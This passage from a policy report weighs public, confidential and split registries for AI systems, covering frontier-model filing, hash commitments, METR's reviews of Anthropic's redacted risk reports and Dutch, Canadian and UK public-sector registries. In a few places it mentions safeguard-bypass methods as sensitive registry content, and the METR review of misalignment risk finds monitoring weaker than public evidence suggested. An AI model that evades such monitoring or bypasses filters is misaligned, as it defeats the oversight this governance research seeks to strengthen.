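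The group's August blueprint for such reporting would cover companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would file confidential reports every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a major change, much as listed companies report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Each report would give the share of computing power devoted to autonomous AI work and the share of its output that humans check. Americans for Responsible Innovation prefers such figures to companies' own estimates because auditors can verify them. The figures are still indirect measures, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there is no agreed way to measure AI's self-improvement.

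The blueprint would keep much less information secret than the 2024 registry would. Companies would publish their safety plans and the test results for any model they release. Research reports would need a public summary only of the section on safety, evaluation and oversight, partly because that section is less commercially sensitive. The government would publish combined figures once a year. States such as California and New York already require companies to publish some information, and the group would let states go further than federal law.

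### Trusting officials whom nobody can check

Hadfield and colleagues argue that it is not democratically legitimate for only company executives to know what frontier models can do. Their registry would extend that knowledge to a few officials, and voters would have to trust those officials to use it well. In August 2026 the White House went further and decided to share its framework for overseeing AI only with a small group of companies. In *Closed-door AI framework leaves public in the dark*, Rocco quotes Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who objects that rules can restrain companies only if outsiders know the rules.

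The same group favours confidential filings, but some of the evidence can stay private even if the rules are public. The danger is greatest when both are secret. The group's blueprint accuses the Trump administration of regularly blocking new models on unspecified criteria. If officials stopped the release of Kestrel 4 under those conditions, outsiders could not tell whether they had found the gap in its filter or disliked Northlight's owners.

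Published rules, yearly totals and court review of emergency orders would give outsiders some ability to hold the regulator accountable. So would whistleblowers, whom the House discussion draft titled *The Great American AI Act* would protect from retaliation. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allies including Consumer Reports and Common Cause want more. In a September letter to the Senate, they complained that neither the public nor lawmakers had meaningful insight into what unreleased models could do, and called for transparent, independent evaluations. A registry that only approved officials could read would still leave the public without that insight.

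Secrecy also makes it harder to notice when a regulator gets too close to the industry. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposes a stronger role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that evaluates AI models. In its annotated critique, the Institute for Security and Technology objects that the plan treats the leading companies as "indispensable partners rather than regulated parties". In a confidential system, those companies may be the only outsiders who know how leniently the regulator treats them, and they have no reason to complain. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes rotating examiners between companies and restricting job moves between the regulator and the industry. These precautions are sensible, but the public would still have trouble seeing whether they worked.

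An honest regulator can also be overwhelmed. The Institute for Progress, in *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI. Even a well-funded office might fall behind. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects that government could keep the necessary experts, but probably not enough to examine every company continuously. Its blueprint would eventually bring in accredited private examiners. McKernon and colleagues are warier of outsourcing, citing the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and Boeing's role in certifying its own aircraft.

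### What hackers could take

A confidential registry would put the weaknesses of every leading model in one place. Governments have failed to protect sensitive records before. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which handles records on federal employees, disclosed that hackers had broken into its systems. McKernon and colleagues, who raise the breach as an objection to their own proposal, put the loss at 22.1 million records and attribute it to a group based in China. The stolen files included background checks on people with security clearances.

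In *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a House of Representatives committee reconstructed the attack on the Office of Personnel Management. The agency learned in March 2014 that an intruder was inside its network, and that intruder took manuals describing the agency's computer systems. While staff watched the first intruder, another entered with a contractor's login and stayed until April 2015. The agency's inspector general had been warning about poor security for years, but officials failed to act on the warnings in time.

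A frontier registry might be easier to secure than the personnel agency's ageing systems, which served a huge number of users. It might hold a few dozen entries and have a handful of readers, so officials could keep it off the internet. But a thief would also need far fewer files, because one page describing how to defeat Kestrel 4's filter could be more useful to an attacker than thousands of personnel records.

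A closer parallel is a programme that McKernon and colleagues cite as a precedent for storing sensitive information securely. US chemical plants holding dangerous substances used to submit security plans and assessments of their own vulnerabilities to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. In January 2024 a hacker got into the online tool that held them. The agency found no evidence that the hacker had taken any data, but warned companies that the hacker might have had access to it. Congress had let the programme's legal authority expire six months earlier, so the agency was still holding the files after it had lost the authority to carry out the inspections that justified collecting them.

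Both cases suggest that a registry should hold as little dangerous detail as possible. Hadfield and colleagues rightly leave the models with their developers, since a thief who stole Kestrel 4 could remove its safeguards. McKernon and colleagues exclude hardware locations for the same reason, but they would collect successful methods of bypassing safeguards, which are at least as useful to an attacker. Northlight could instead show inspectors the gap in its filter at its own offices and file only a note that a gap exists. The registry could delete the note once Northlight repairs the gap, but someone investigating a later harm might need to know that it had existed.

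## The case for splitting entries into public and restricted parts

If Northlight files only a note that Kestrel 4's filter has a gap, and inspectors see the details at the company's offices, the registry entry is already split into public and restricted parts. Supporters of split entries would divide the whole form this way and name regulators, auditors or approved researchers as the readers of the restricted part.

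Supporters of split entries argue that only some fields in an entry are dangerous to disclose. Knowing that Northlight owns Kestrel 4, for example, doesn't help anyone build a weapon. A registry that hides every field about a frontier model therefore withholds a lot of harmless information, as does the EU database's closed section for police and border systems.

ClaimSort's entry is easy to split. Norvale could publish eight of the nine rows and give the €200 threshold only to the city's auditors and to any court that asks for it. Kestrel 4's entry takes more judgement. The public part might state that Northlight found a serious biological risk and added a filter, while only officials see the exact test scores. A would-be attacker could still learn from this that the model is capable, though less precisely. Whoever splits the entry also has to consider combinations of rows, because the test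 result and the filter gap are more dangerous together than apart. Combinations of entries matter too, since public "high" or "low" biology ratings for forty models amount to a ranking.

### Ways to withhold a field

The simplest tool is a redaction with a stated reason. Northlight's public entry would keep the row for known weaknesses and fill it with a line such as "one weakness withheld for security until repaired". The American Freedom of Information Act works similarly. Officials mark each deletion with the exemption they rely on, and the requester can challenge the deletion in court, where a judge may read the missing text.

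Delayed publication suits facts that become less dangerous with time. For example, US law lets the makers of unapproved medical devices postpone posting their trial records. The filter gap would naturally be published after its repair, but then a company that never repaired the gap would never have to publish it. A fixed deadline avoids that problem but risks publishing a gap that can still be exploited. Delay helps less with Kestrel 4's laboratory-planning score, which stays dangerous to disclose until comparable models are easy to get.

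A registry can open its restricted part to vetted outsiders. Since October 2025 the EU has let approved researchers study internal data from the largest online platforms. A national regulator checks that applicants belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the work and can keep the data safe. A platform may object that access would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but the regulator decides. Such a system has to exist before anybody needs it. In 2012, for example, American officials could not find a workable way to share redacted flu papers with selected scientists.

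Vetted readers also have to keep secrets. METR (2026), a Californian nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are working on, and they refer to it by a code name. These precautions take time and money, which a university department or a small newspaper may not have.

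Another option is to let one independent reviewer read everything and publish a summary. The reviewer can tell the public whether the missing material supports the company's conclusions, and far fewer people handle the dangerous details, but readers have to trust the reviewer's judgement. According to a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur, METR proposed a mixture of these channels in 2025, with developers sharing sensitive information through governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. METR conceded that disclosure duties might discourage developers from looking for risks.

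### Proving later what a company knew

A cryptographic commitment lets a company withhold a fact now and prove later that it had already written the fact down. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. The same text always produces the same string, and changing even one comma produces a completely different string. Nobody has a practical way to work back from the string to the text.

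Suppose Northlight describes its filter gap in a document on 3 March and publishes the document's hash that day. In June it repairs the gap and publishes the document. Anyone can then compute the document's hash and check that it matches the one published in March. If somebody misused the model in April, Northlight could not claim that it had only discovered the gap in May.

If the document is short, an attacker who suspected that Kestrel 4 had trouble with mixed languages could hash a few thousand likely sentences and look for a match. Northlight would therefore add a long random string to the document before hashing it, and keep that string secret until June.

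Anthropic has used commitments on a large scale for software flaws. In April 2026 it announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched that day, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Anthropic published hashes for many of them and promised to reveal the details once a fix was in place.

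By 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger (2026) held 7,349 commitments. One entry, dated 31 October and with a hash starting 0148f65dd05a, shows that the software's maintainers have received a report and that both Claude and an outside security firm rated the flaw highly severe. The name of the software and the type of flaw will appear only when the disclosure window closes. For flaws that Anthropic has not yet reported, the ledger gives only a hash and a date.

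Withdrawn entries stay on the page with a label. Otherwise, a company could commit to many different statements and later reveal only the one that made it look good.

The dates are less reliable because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company calculated a hash or first listed it. A government registry could solve this by recording the date it received each hash. Even then, a hash would not show that the hidden text was true, or that the company had hashed everything it knew. Disclosure can also be slow. Anthropic knew of patches for 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers, so much of the ledger will probably stay hidden for a while.

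### How current laws divide the information

Several governments already publish some information about AI and reserve the rest for officials, although only New York and China run anything like a registry.

| Rules | What the public sees | Who reads the rest | Who decides what to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Company's safety framework; a report on each new model | Office of Emergency Services | The company, on grounds set by law |
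| New York, RAISE Act | Names of registered developers; safety framework; model reports | State officials | The company, on grounds set by law |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Safety framework | State officials and, from 2028, independent auditors | Mostly the company |
| EU, general-purpose models | List of models with systemic risk; summary of training data | European Commission | The Commission for its list, the company for its own summaries |
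| China, algorithm filing | Algorithm's name, provider, purpose and filing number | Cyberspace Administration of China | The regulator |

California's law has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must tell the Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The state's public records law does not cover these filings, but from 2027 the office will publish an anonymized yearly summary of the incidents. California, like New York, requires companies to explain their redactions. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years, so the state could check a suspicious redaction long afterwards, but no one is required to check redactions routinely.

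Illinois follows the general pattern but is also the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026. If those audits cover redactions, an auditor with the full text could tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm) if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and the Commission must keep a public list of such models while protecting trade secrets. The technical documentation stays private. Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also send the Commission a detailed report on each model's risks, but they need to publish a summary only if that would help assess or reduce those risks.

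This arrangement can miss models that a company keeps for its own staff, as can the registry that McKernon and colleagues proposed. The amended Act, in the text compiled by Osborne Clarke, does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. California's summaries of internal use would cover such models, but the public could not read the summaries.

China comes closest to a split entry. Convergence Analysis (2024), a research group, traces its filing system to 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, which regulators later extended to AI-generated media and large language models. A provider whose algorithm could influence public opinion must file basic facts and a self-assessment report within ten days of launch. The regulator publishes the basic facts with a filing number but withholds the self-assessment. The provider must display the number in its app,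 so users can match the app to its official entry, which none of the three American laws makes possible.

Since the regulator decides which parts of an entry are public, a Chinese company cannot withhold an awkward fact by declaring it too sensitive to publish. But only the regulator reads the restricted part, so independent researchers and reporters cannot check whether the self-assessments are honest.

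### The chemical accident reports

The United States has used split entries for chemical plants for more than 25 years. Under a 1990 law, plants that hold large amounts of certain dangerous substances file risk management plans with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Each plan lists the chemicals, the plant's recent accidents and its safety measures, and describes a worst-case scenario. For a toxic gas, the plant typically assumes that its largest tank empties in ten minutes, then estimates how far the gas would travel and how many people live within that distance.

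The EPA intended to put the plans online when the first ones arrived in June 1999. The FBI and the chemical industry objected to publishing the worst-case sections, because a terrorist could sort a national database by the number of people at risk. That August, Congress blocked the release of those sections for a year while the Justice Department studied the danger and the EPA studied the benefits.

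Under rules issued in 2000, the government settled on providing access through at least 50 federal reading rooms. Visitors who show identification can read the worst-case sections for up to ten plants a month anywhere in the country, as well as for plants near their home or workplace. They may take notes but not make copies.

Under the limit, one person would need about a century to read the files on all of the roughly 12,000 plants. This makes it hard for an attacker to rank targets, but just as hard for a journalist to find out where the most people live beside a chlorine tank. Residents lost convenience more than legal access. Someone checking whether a school is in the danger zone may have to take a day off work and drive to another city, which is enough to deter most people. A neighbourhood group also can't take the document home to show the council.

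After the attacks of September 2001, the EPA also removed the rest of the plans from its website, including the accident histories, which Congress had never restricted. Anyone could still request them, and in 2023 the Data Liberation Project, which obtains and publishes government datasets, put a copy online. In March 2024, the EPA opened its own search tool and issued a rule requiring plants to give safety information to people living within six miles who ask for it. It took the tool down in April 2025, and in early 2026 it proposed to roll back much of the 2024 rule. The worst-case sections stayed in the reading rooms throughout.

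Nobody has publicly linked an attack on an American chemical plant to the plans. This is weak evidence for either side, because the full set of worst cases never went online and such attacks are rare anyway. The lack of a known link is somewhat stronger evidence about the less sensitive parts, which were online for about two years and again after 2023. It suggests the EPA could have left those parts on its website.

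Which fields an entry contains can matter more than who may read them. In 2013 a fertiliser store in West, Texas, exploded and killed 15 people. The company had filed a plan for a leak of ammonia gas, but the plan did not cover the ammonium nitrate that exploded, because that chemical was not on the EPA's list of regulated substances. Neighbours who read the plan would have prepared for a gas leak instead of an explosion.

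### When the company makes the redactions

A chemical plant cannot choose which sections of its plan go to the reading room, but frontier AI companies mostly make their own redactions. This raises the worry that they will hide embarrassing information by calling it dangerous. METR has tested this arrangement more than anyone else, by reading both the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk reports.

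Early reviews of redactions were reassuring. METR (2025) found in October that the redactions in one of Anthropic's risk reports were justified on balance. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, assessed five more redactions, four of which protected intellectual property, for scope, justification, balance and materiality. Materiality matters most to outsiders, who can accept a redaction that would not change their conclusions. A trial that spring covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from cases marked in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

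A company can also leave evidence out of a report from the start, and then there is no redaction to review. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on evidence that it did not include. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) did not assess whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

By the autumn, the withheld material mattered more. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined for METR Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's wishes. They worked only from the internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. They agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples that Anthropic had withheld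 from the public led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so the redactions had, intentionally or not, made the company's safeguards look better.

Anthropic had also asked Claude to review the risk assessment. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company redacted one incident in full, although Claude had called it among the most informative. Yet the same public report disclosed that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms for eleven months, while roughly 50,000 people had access. That disclosure suggests the company was not trying to hide everything embarrassing.

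For its next project, METR spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, interviewing Anthropic's researchers and studying internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and to state whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

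Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists what METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. This reason covers both protecting trade secrets and protecting the public from a faster race, and an outsider can't tell which justified a particular cut.

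One difference between the public and private versions of the August report is harder to explain on either ground. The public version put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The exact number mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for AI-driven research, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed it. It is hard to see what a rival could have learned from Anthropic's doubt about whether the speed-up exceeded two.

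Critics question whether a reviewer in METR's position can be independent. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and close social ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at will. Bot Mutiny reports that during the autumn project Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. One METR team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Still, METR disclosed these conflicts itself and published findings unfavourable to Anthropic.

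In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and gave up the power to veto their reports, but kept a right to narrow redactions. SE Gyges had already objected in September to Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators, which the company compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. METR's access still depends on Anthropic's consent, although a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Giving up the veto will help readers only if "narrow" has a strict meaning, because in November Anthropic removed most of the key evidence without blocking the report.

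The British Parliament has since run into the same problem. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted November report, and the company declined. On 4 December Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asked for a confidential copy within a week, arguing that a company with a good reason not to publish something can still show it to a committee in private. A registry with split entries could settle such requests in advance. The law would name the readers of the restricted part, and a regulator or court would rule on disputed redactions. The company would file a hash of the full report on the day it published the shorter one, so those readers could check that they had received the original.

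## The sceptical case: have public registries made anyone accountable?

Supporters of public, confidential and split registries all assume that somebody will read the entries and act on them. Sceptics doubt that this happens often. Governments have been publishing registries for six years, which is long enough to look for results. But nearly all the evidence concerns public-sector tools like ClaimSort, so it is a weak guide to how a registry of frontier models would work.

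### Eight entries in two cities

Less than a month after Amsterdam and Helsinki announced their registries in September 2020, the philosopher Luciano Floridi praised them in an editorial, arguing that cities would use AI better simply because somebody might be watching. Cath and Jansen (2021), in *Dutch Comfort*, replied that there was very little to scrutinise. Helsinki listed five systems, mostly chatbots. Amsterdam listed three: one checked parked cars, one sorted complaints about public spaces, and one estimated which homes people were illegally letting to tourists.

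Neither city listed a system for welfare or law enforcement, the fields where Cath and Jansen saw the greatest danger of discrimination. Registration was voluntary, and they thought political pressures would probably keep cities from adding their most sensitive tools. Amsterdam also listed only its own systems, so its register included the city's parking scanners but not the commercial scanning cars on the same streets. It included a crowd-monitoring experiment but not the police's face-recognition trials in the same places.

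Cath and Jansen called this "ethics theater", after security theatre, meaning visible precautions that make people feel safer without protecting them. They feared that displaying harmless tools would make AI look like an ordinary utility, and that cities would then not ask whether to automate a service at all.

Eight entries are little evidence for such a broad charge, and Cath and Jansen themselves called registries a laudable first step. They also described the entries as largely uncontentious, although the holiday-letting tool singled out residents for suspicion much as ClaimSort does. Their point about missing systems is stronger, and a much larger registry now makes it possible to test.

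### What the Dutch registry leaves out

The Netherlands opened a national registry in 2022. The government introduced it in the wake of the childcare benefits scandal, according to Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). Amsterdam merged its own list into the national one at the start of 2025 and now has 69 entries there.

On 5 June 2026 the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 descriptions, 40% more than eleven months earlier, and 513 affiliated organisations, many of which had published nothing. More than four in ten of the 342 Dutch municipalities, including Maastricht, Zwolle and Dordrecht, had no entry. This was still an improvement on what Nieuwenhuizen found in *Algorithm Registers* (2025). Peljto and colleagues note that more than half of municipalities had registered nothing at that time.

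As of June, the organisations had labelled 41 of their own entries as high-risk AI systems, 653 as "impactful" algorithms and 757 as other algorithms. Officials thus consider nearly half of the listed systems consequential, so Cath and Jansen's complaint about trivial entries is out of date.

*AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024), an audit by the Netherlands Court of Audit, covers 433 AI systems that 70 central government organisations said they used or had used. Only 5% of these systems, about 22, were in the registry. The police had the most systems, with 23.

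The 5% figure sounds worse than it is, because the total includes 167 experiments and 141 systems that the organisations had already dropped. The full Dutch report, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, puts the number in use at 120. Even if all 22 registered systems were among those 120, more than four in five of the systems in use would be unregistered. NL Times (2024) reported that the audit left out military and intelligence systems, and chatbots that employees used on their own initiative.

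In a written exchange in parliament (Ergin and Szabó, 2025), Ergin, a member for the party DENK, asked why so few systems were in a registry that existed because of the benefits scandal. Szabó, the state secretary for the interior, answered that organisations need not register every system, and gave as examples experiments that never affected the public and systems with mainly indirect effects. That is a reasonable defence of some of the gaps, since about two-thirds of the systems in the audit mainly supported internal work. Szabó added that all ministries had promised to register at least their high-risk systems by the end of 2025.

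However, each organisation decides for itself which of its systems are high-risk. The auditors warned that organisations have an incentive to choose a lower category because it brings fewer obligations. Szabó did not share the concern and pointed out that regulators could punish misclassification under the EU's AI Act. Any such punishment is now further off because lawmakers have postponed the Act's high-risk rules.

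Progress also varies between ministries. The Dutch Ministry of Climate and Green Growth told parliament in 2025 that the organisations under it had no algorithms in the registry. The finance ministry planned to finish registering the tax and customs authorities' algorithms that year, but not to finish those of the benefits agency, whose fraud checks caused the scandal, until 2026.

The entries can be unreliable. In a student thesis on the early registry, Janssen found that organisations had correctly filled in, on average, only 15% of the fields that required a particular type of data. The interior ministry has since asked the government's audit service to examine how consistently organisations complete their entries, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (2026). The ministry also wants 1,600 entries by the end of 2026, a target that organisations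 can help meet by registering their simplest tools first.

### What officials gain from filling in the form

Nieuwenhuizen examined whether anybody benefits from the Dutch registry. The study drew on 33 policy documents and interviews with 27 people, some from the public organisations that write the entries and others from the oversight authorities and campaign groups that might use them. Organisations disclosed selectively, and the watchdogs did not find the registry useful. One likely reason is that only 5% of entries included an assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights, a figure that Peljto and colleagues take from the same research. (It is a coincidence that the auditors also arrived at 5%.)

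Nieuwenhuizen found a potential "disciplining effect" on the organisations themselves. To write an entry, officials had to ask whether the system was justified, which law allowed it and how they were managing its risks. Nieuwenhuizen concluded that the registry was "a meaningful box-ticking exercise" but not yet a meaningful tool for transparency. Peljto and colleagues report that Van Vliet and colleagues reached similar findings in six case studies of Dutch public organisations. Lisette Kalshoven, who leads Amsterdam's digital rights team, told Digital Government that by being open about an algorithm "you push yourself as an organisation to stay critical".

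Much of this evidence comes from officials describing their own conduct, which weakens it. Interviews can show that a form made people think, but not how many systems they changed or abandoned as a result.

If the effect is real, Floridi was partly right. An official who expects a stranger to read the entry may take more care with it, even if no stranger ever does. But officials might also take more care simply because they have to answer the questions, whoever reads the answers. In that case, a government could get much of the benefit from a compulsory internal inventory, without publishing anything an attacker could use. Nieuwenhuizen's interviews cannot separate the effect of filling in the form from the effect of publishing it. The difference matters most for the dangerous fields, because publishing them is justified only if it achieves something that a confidential filing would not.

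### Canada's missing people and Germany's many lists

Canada released its first federal registry in November 2025, partly to help departments avoid duplicating one another's work. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies. They counted the systems by type, user and developer, and coded the descriptions by hand for how they dealt with human discretion, office procedure and the algorithm itself.

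Das and colleagues found that departments used 86% of the systems internally, for efficiency. The entries described the technology in some detail, including who developed it and what data it used. They gave much less detail on how far employees could use their own judgement, what training they needed and how they handled uncertain results. Das and colleagues call the result "visibility without contestability". A claimant reading a ClaimSort entry of this kind would learn that the tool produces a score, but not whether a caseworker may ignore it.

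The 86% could arise without Canadian departments hiding their contentious systems, because governments may use AI mostly for paperwork, as the Dutch auditors found when they asked organisations directly. The finding about omissions is firmer because anyone can check what a published entry lacks. However, the coding involves judgement, and the team did not calculate how often its coders agreed. Some of the missing information may also exist in the separate impact assessments that Canada has required federal agencies to complete for automated decision systems since 2019.

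The missing information that most concerned Das and colleagues is also some of the safest to publish. Someone trying to cheat ClaimSort would gain little from learning that caseworkers can overrule it or how many days of training they receive. The Canadian registry could therefore become much more useful to the public without creating much of a hazard.

Germany, by contrast, has several lists but no federal registry. Peljto and colleagues counted at least five federal and state initiatives that publish information about AI systems. They audited the two main ones, Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI possibilities") and Plattform Lernende Systeme ("learning systems platform"). Their checklist used the goals of a proposed national registry that Lorenz designed in a 2025 report for AlgorithmWatch.

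The largest gaps were in information about training data and risk assessments. It was also hard to tell which systems were in use. Lorenz had found that only a quarter of the marketplace's systems were operating, and Peljto and colleagues put the share at two-thirds in May 2026. Some systems appeared on several platforms under different names or with conflicting descriptions, so a resident could easily mistake one tool for two.

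The audit is a harsh test, since it measures the platforms against a standard they never adopted, and reporting to the marketplace is voluntary. It is better evidence of what happens without a registry than of a registry's failure.

### How the scandals came out

Courts, lawyers and reporters have exposed the best-known abuses. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud, violated human rights. A coalition of privacy groups, a trade union and two writers had brought the case. The government had disclosed little about how SyRI worked, and Cath and Jansen doubt that officials would have put it in a registry. A lawyer, journalists and members of parliament exposed the childcare benefits scandal.

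Both cases began before the Dutch registries opened, so they cannot count as failures of registration. Two later cases are harder to dismiss. In 2023, after the national registry had opened, Dutch reporters asked lawyers about students whom DUO, the student finance agency, had accused of lying about where they lived. Nearly all of the lawyers' clients had a migration background, and the government apologised the following year. The lawyers' files revealed a pattern in who was accused that a registry entry describing the purpose and data of DUO's system might not have revealed.

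In Britain, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, used a freedom of information request in 2024 to obtain the Department for Work and Pensions' analysis of a model that flags suspicious claims for benefit advances. The department had found that the model flagged some groups more than others. The department was among the first that the government had ordered to publish records of their algorithmic tools, but to learn of this disparity the charity needed the test results, which are more detailed than a typical registry entry.

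Scandals are a biased sample, because nobody writes a news story when a campaigner emails a council about a registry entry and the council quietly fixes the system. Registries can also lose the traces of such changes. In 2021 Amsterdam removed two entries from its list, including one for a camera experiment that used gait recognition to check whether people were keeping 1.5 metres apart during the pandemic. The page about that system stayed online, but the homepage no longer linked to it. Cath and Jansen could not tell why the city had removed the entries. It may have been responding to criticism or just ending a trial.

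Lorenz's design would make such cases easier to follow, because the registry would keep a dated copy of every version of an entry. Any reader could also send feedback through the registry. If officials then had to give a reason for each withdrawal, researchers could count how often a reader's objection led to a change.

### Whether compulsory registries would do better

Defenders of registries reply that the weak results come from voluntary, unverified lists, and that governments have hardly tried anything stronger. Leslie and Selman compared five jurisdictions in 2024 and, according to Peljto and colleagues, found that none had comprehensive, legally enforceable disclosure standards for public-sector AI.

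The United Kingdom offers a partial test. It first published its recording standard in November 2021 and made it mandatory for central government in February 2024. By May 2025 public bodies had published 59 records, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). Of these, 53 were published in the previous 12 months, which leaves six from the first two and a half years.

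The duty probably caused much but not all of the increase, because at least ten of the new records came from local authorities and devolved administrations. The records include the Met Office's weather-forecasting supercomputer, which few people would want to challenge. But they also include a tool that rates how likely garages are to break vehicle-testing rules, and one that Camden Council uses to identify tenants who are falling behind on rent.

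A registry can attract many entries without a general legal duty to register. The Dutch registry had more than a thousand in July 2025, partly because municipalities take part and it accepts quite simple algorithms. That September, in response to a question from parliament, the state secretary for the interior wrote to the lower house that the government had decided against creating such a duty for the time being, preferring guidance and agreements between public bodies (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025).

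The British duty is also weaker than "mandatory" suggests. *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, the government's guidance, requires departments to publish a record "or show how you plan to publish" one. Each department searches for its own tools and decides which ones the rules cover, so it publishes nothing about a tool that it overlooks or judges to have no significant influence on decisions.

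Independent checks would address this better than a stricter duty alone. The Dutch auditors found the gaps by asking each organisation for a full list of its systems and comparing it with the registry. Auditors in other countries could do the same every year, publish the share of missing systems without naming sensitive ones, and check a sample of entries against internal documents. The EU database will be the first large test of a legal duty, although providers will still classify their own systems.

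Even complete and accurate entries would need people to read them. The Dutch data protection authority's *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024) describes a shortage of such readers at local level, where public bodies use most of the government's AI systems. Council members doubted that they knew enough about AI, and only a few local audit offices did occasional research on it. Cath and Jansen similarly write that a small, overworked group of experts, campaigners and journalists does most of the scrutiny. A duty to publish increases these people's workload without giving them more time.

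According to Peljto and colleagues, Nieuwenhuizen therefore concludes that registries meant for outside accountability should be written for such intermediaries rather than the general public. A resident may be satisfied with a paragraph on what ClaimSort does, but an auditor or reporter would want error rates for different groups, the rights assessment and the history of changes. Writing for these readers would make it harder to decide what to withhold.

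### What governments exempt

The UK has an unusually clear procedure for deciding what to withhold. Under the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), officials withhold whatever they would withhold if someone requested the full record under freedom of information law. They may withhold information to stop people gaming the tool, for example, or to protect national security or commercial secrets. The policy warns them against using commercial secrecy too broadly and advises them to tell suppliers about the publication rules when inviting bids.

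Officials should normally keep the field and give a vaguer answer, or mark it as exempt and state a reason. The result resembles a split entry, except that officials only imagine the full version and never have to write it down, so an auditor might find no restricted part to read.

The Dutch competition regulator, ACM, also describes some of its algorithms only in broad terms. Its staff told Digital Government that revealing exactly how the algorithms worked could undermine the regulator's oversight of companies.

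Leaving a whole system out of a registry is much cruder than withholding only the sensitive fields, because the harmless fields disappear too. Today's entries contain little that would help an attacker, so leaving a system out usually gives up a lot of accountability for very little security. Excluding a covert police tool is more reasonable if suspects could change their behaviour just because they knew it existed.

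British police forces do not have to publish records, because they are operationally independent of the government. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* to an information request in 2024 listed only two policing records. One was for DARAT, a tool used by the Hampshire and Thames Valley forces, and the other was for West Midlands Police's analysis of sexual convictions. The forces published these records voluntarily, which suggests that police can disclose at least some of their systems safely.

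The policy allows a central government department to publish no record of a tool if it would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists. Such exemptions are meant to be unusual, but outsiders cannot check, because a missing entry is as ambiguous as a blank field. Each department could report how many tools it had exempted in full and let an auditor confirm the number. In a large department, this would reveal almost nothing about any particular tool, but in a small agency even a count of one might reveal that the tool exists.

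## Tracing incidents and supporting research

Sceptics judge registries mainly by whether residents, councillors and reporters use them. Investigators use them more narrowly, to trace incidents. When they suspect that an AI system played a part in a known harm, they work back from the harm to the system, version, provider and deployer involved. Once they have found the fault, they can use the same records to warn everyone else who runs the product.

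### From a harm to its cause

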